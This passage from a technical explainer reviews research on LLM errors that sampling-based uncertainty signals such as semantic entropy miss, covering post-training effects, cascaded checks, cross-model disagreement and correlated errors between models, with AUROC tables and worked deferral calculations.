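Methods for resolving conflicts between signals help only when at least one signal indicates a problem. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples and states 95% confidence in it. Agreement is 1, semantic entropy is 0 and the conformal set contains one answer. The case passes every threshold used for Cases A and B, so the system gives the wrong answer.

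Such errors also limit how far sampling can reduce selective risk. A signal that depends only on how the samples divide among answers gives all unanimous answers the same score. If 5% of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, and split answers are wrong more often, no threshold on that signal can bring selective risk below 5%. An engineer with a 2% target would have to defer every question or find another source of evidence.

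### How common consistent errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. The model answers a question once with randomness switched off, then 15 more times with moderate randomness. The first answer is a consistent error if it is wrong and all 16 answers mean the same thing, judged by the method used in semantic entropy.

In tests on trivia and science questions with Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but sampling can catch a smaller share of its errors.

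Tan and colleagues then tested how well several signals separated each type of error from right answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both question sets. The last two rows use correctness probes.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
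| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer in the test has an entropy of 0, no right answer can score as more certain, so AUROC can't exceed 0.5. If 90% of the right answers also have an entropy of 0, AUROC is 0.45.

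The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't fix those signals in advance. P(True) was still somewhat useful, especially on trivia, where it scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The probe did better, although its range fell to 0.69–0.79 when it was trained and tested on different datasets. These signals can therefore help detect consistent errors that repeated sampling misses.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

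A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They placed each question in a longer prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly.

Even with each measure of certainty set at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the errors looked certain, depending on the model and the measure. The measures included token probability and semantic entropy. Tuning a model to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of the errors from the original Mistral 7B had a probability above 0.5 on the first token of the answer. In the tuned version, about 20% had a probability above 0.9. Measured certainty on errors was at least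 as high in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters as in one with 9 billion.

The confident errors recurred across prompts, so they weren't just noise. On trivia, 36% of the high-probability errors that the tuned Mistral model made under at least one of two prompts appeared under both, compared with 8% for random selections of its errors. But Simhi and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to cause mistakes, so their results don't show how often these errors occur in ordinary use.

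The study suggests asking the question again in plain words, which might expose errors that resampling the same prompt would repeat. For multiple-choice questions, an engineer can also shuffle the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested shuffling on 48 graduate-level science questions, with 50 samples for each of three orderings. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orderings for only 56% of the questions. High agreement under one ordering may therefore partly reflect the option's position in the list.

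### How post-training affects the signals

Post-training turns a base model into one that follows instructions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on about 22,000 factual questions before and after post-training. They counted the wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 0.95. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show what share of all answers at or above that threshold were wrong.

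| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share wrong before | Share wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

After post-training, the number of confident errors rose by a factor of between 10 and 35, partly because token confidence rose in general and many more right answers also passed the threshold. The share of confident answers that were wrong matters more for deferral. At the same threshold, this share rose from below 4% before post-training to between about 11% and 26% afterwards.

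The exact multiples are uncertain. For Qwen3 8B, the paper reports a 35-fold increase in one comparison and a 10-fold increase in another. The original models were also prompted with example questions and answers, while the post-trained ones were prompted in a chat format. But when Huang and colleagues removed the chat format for three models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 98.6% of them, so faulty grading can't explain the result.

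When Huang and colleagues resampled the confident errors at a typical level of randomness, the same false answer recurred for 68% of them. With more randomness, the figure fell to between 44% and 50% for the two models they tested, though the right answer still rarely appeared. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 afterwards.

Among answers with a token confidence of at least 0.95, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities still carried some information about errors, scoring 0.69 to 0.73, while sample agreement scored only 0.52 to 0.54. Deferring the 20% of these answers with the highest entropy raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the rest from 73.8% to 79.3%. The gain is useful, but with a deferral penalty of 0.2, deferring all of these answers would still be slightly better than giving the remaining 80%.

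Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to direct preference optimization, a common training method that rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between preferred and rejected responses, however wide the gap already is. If the model doesn't know the relevant fact, this training can raise its confidence without making it more accurate. Capping the gap reduced confident errors by 35% compared with the standard method after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after one pass. This supports their explanation mainly for prolonged training.

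Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, studied how post-training affects the variety of sampled answers, drawing ten samples for each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten samples fell into one meaning group. Signals based on those groups have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these questions, because every question gets the same score. Token entropy, averaged over the tokens of a single answer, scored 0.60, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on alone.

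The 40% figure depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu merged answers that shared enough pairs of letters. Grouping by similarity between numerical representations of the text raised the figure to 79%. On a subset of 200 questions, the letter-pair method gave 28.5%, while testing whether answers implied each other gave 6% to 9%. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group also dropped, from 32% to 8% on 50 questions, when Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens.

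The effect also varied between models. Qwen3 14B had a single group on 28.5% of the questions in the 200-question subset, up from 1% before post-training. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Post-training can affect one signal much more than another, as results for Tülu 3 show. Liu found almost no loss of variety in the model's samples, but Huang and colleagues found 852 confident errors, compared with 63 for the original Llama. The answers in Huang's study averaged about three tokens, while those in Liu's were much longer and had more room to vary. An engineer therefore needs to test each signal on answers like those the system will give.

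### Why the signals work better on reasoning tasks

Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of up to 0.72 on school maths problems. Answering only the half of the problems with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%, and answering only the half with the shortest responses raised it to 96.0%. For the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested, stated confidence and agreement together also did well in maths, with an AUROC of 0.88.

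This difference between calculation errors and factual errors probably comes from how they arise. A long calculation can go wrong at many steps, and different mistakes tend to produce different numbers. If a model's mistakes led to five wrong numbers equally often, ten wrong samples would all match only about once in two million times. A false fact can come from a single recall error, which the model may repeat in every sample. Questions about common misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, make such errors especially likely.

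The form of the answer matters too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that confident errors on AIME, a maths competition with numerical answers, often had no single stable wrong answer. But GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every set-up on 28% of the multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. Both sets of questions require reasoning, but different mistakes can easily lead to the same wrong choice when there are only a few options.

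Repeated errors still occur on reasoning tasks, and wrong answers outvoted right ones on many of Li and Long's competition maths problems. Which errors look confident also depends on the signal. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found many wrong AIME answers among the most confident errors under a score based on token probabilities, whereas legal questions stood out under a sampling-based score. The poor AUROC of final-answer probabilities in Damani and colleagues' maths tests fits this pattern.

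### Liu's cascade of checks

Because no single signal worked on every kind of question, Liu proposes a cascade of five checks, ordered from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Measure the token entropy of the answer.
2. Measure how closely the question resembles others in a reference collection.
3. Check whether the question concerns events after the model's training data ended.
4. Look for missing links between the people or things in the question.
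5. Compare the answer with outside sources.

Each check has two thresholds. The system flags the answer if the check finds it clearly uncertain, accepts it if the check finds it clearly safe, and otherwise moves on to the next check. If the checks cost c₁, c₂ and so on, and a share β of cases passes on from each, the average cost is

c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …

In a test with the first two checks, 57% of questions needed only the first, which adds almost no computation. The AUROC was 0.538, about the same as the 0.532 from running both checks on every question. A version with three checks reached 0.601, compared with 0.586 for token entropy alone. The cascade therefore saves computation but adds little accuracy on these questions.

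It also has a serious weakness with consistent errors. A wrong answer with low token entropy can pass the first check as clearly safe, so the system never compares it with outside sources, which might have exposed the error. An engineer could send important answers straight to the last check, however safe they look. But Liu tested that check using the benchmark's reference answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have, so its accuracy in practice is unknown.

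### Why a second model can help

A second model has different training and may make different mistakes, so it can provide evidence about whether the answer is true, which more samples from the same model cannot. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors and found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them.

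Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a score. They calculate two quantities:

own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own samples

cross-model disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its samples and other models' samples

The difference between the cross-model disagreement and the model's own disagreement shows how much more the model's answers differ from other models' answers than from each other. Hamidieh and colleagues add this difference to the model's own disagreement, so the total equals the cross-model disagreement. In Case B, the model's own disagreement is 0. If six of eight answers from other models differed from its unanimous answer, the cross-model disagreement would be 0.75.

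The main tests compared two samples from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with ten samples from one model. Comparing models raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks, by 0.15 on questions that combine facts from several documents but by much less on TruthfulQA and school maths. The extra disagreement with other models best separated right answers from wrong ones when the model's own samples agreed, which is where sampling one model fails.

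The gains in accuracy were smaller. When the system answered 80% of the multi-document questions, accuracy was 69.2% with the cross-model score and 66.2% with the model's own disagreement. On TruthfulQA, the cross-model score did slightly worse, with 73.0% accuracy compared with 75.0%.

Like sample agreement, the method works best when a question has one right answer. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that choosing models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches.

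Tan and colleagues' method takes less computation because the second model only has to read the first model's answer. A probe then predicts from the second model's activations whether the answer is right, and the system takes a weighted average of this score and one from the first model's own probe, using weights learned from labelled questions. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the AUROC for consistent errors rose from 0.825 with its own probe to 0.845 when a small Llama model was added and 0.879 when a large one was added instead. If the first model's activations are unavailable, an engineer can use the second model's probe alone, which scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in this test.

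### When models share errors

Comparing two models' answers helps less if both have learned the same falsehood. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, models matched substantially more often than the one-third of the time expected from random choices. Two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so choosing better models may make their remaining errors harder to detect by comparison.

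Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models with up to 405 billion parameters to judge claims as true or false. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁)] · √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, this overlap is 9.8%, and with 0.26, it is 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, the overlap falls to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate second model helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

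Gorbett and colleagues used probes of the models' activations and found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher, so a model from a different developer is not a reliable safeguard by itself. These results may overstate the problem for open questions, because two wrong verdicts on a true-or-false claim always match, while two wrong names or dates often differ.

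Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", at least one verdict must be wrong. But if two models reject the true claim and accept the false one, each is consistent and the check misses their shared error.

### Case B and the unanimous, confident answer

In the earlier odds calculation, Case B had a 73% chance of being right. Under the same assumptions, the odds that a unanimous answer with 95% stated confidence is right are 4 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance. Suppose a second model repeats 80% of the first model's right answers. The table shows how the second model's answer changes these estimates if it repeats 10% of the first model's wrong answers, and if it repeats 60%.

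| Second model's result | Case B | Unanimous, 95% stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | 73% | 94% |
| Repeats 10% of errors: same answer | 96% | 99% |
| Repeats 10% of errors: different answer | 37% | 78% |
| Repeats 60% of errors: same answer | 78% | 96% |
| Repeats 60% of errors: different answer | 57% | 89% |

If deferring incurs a loss of 0.2, the threshold for answering is 80%. In Case B, consulting a second model with mostly different errors then lowers the expected loss from 0.20 to about 0.11, not counting the resources needed to run it, because the system can answer instead of deferring when the two models agree. But if the second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors, consulting it doesn't help, because the system should defer Case B whatever the second model answers.

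For the unanimous, confident answer, even the better second model lowers the expected loss by only about 0.005. Most of the answers it disputes are right, so the benefit of catching errors barely exceeds the loss from the extra deferrals. The check helps more when errors are more serious relative to deferral. If each deferral counts as a loss of 0.05, the 94% estimate is just below the 95% threshold. Without a second opinion, the system would defer, for a loss of 0.05. Consulting the better second model reduces the expected loss to about 0.02.

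### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Some evidence suggests the problem persists at larger sizes. Tan and colleagues found consistent errors in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short factual questions, where disagreement among each model's own answers had AUROCs of only 0.59 and 0.53. Adding the comparison with other models raised these to 0.70 and 0.58.

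*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models from six labs, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or higher, and only 15 were rated below 50. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, so its stated confidence could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones, while Fable 5 used more of the scale. These results cover only stated confidence, and don't show whether the models would repeat their errors if sampled again.

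*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested another kind of check on seven recent models. Each model gave the probability of a statement directly, then the probabilities of simpler parts that together determine it. If the direct figure is 70% but the parts imply 50%, the model is inconsistent. Within every model, answers with large gaps between the two figures had two to five times the error of consistent ones. This check needs no labels and could flag some answers that look certain when sampled. Some models' inconsistencies persisted when the questions were reworded, so averaging over more samples wouldn't remove them.

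Recent models can also be confidently wrong, but the rates measured on small models may not apply to them. Even among the small models Liu tested, the share of questions for which all sampled answers had the same meaning ranged from 0.5% to 28.5%. An engineer can measure the error rate for a particular model by sampling several answers to each of a set of labelled questions and counting how many of the unanimous, confident answers are wrong. If 15 out of 300 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 8%.

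The engineer should also check the apparent errors by hand. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. On six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right.
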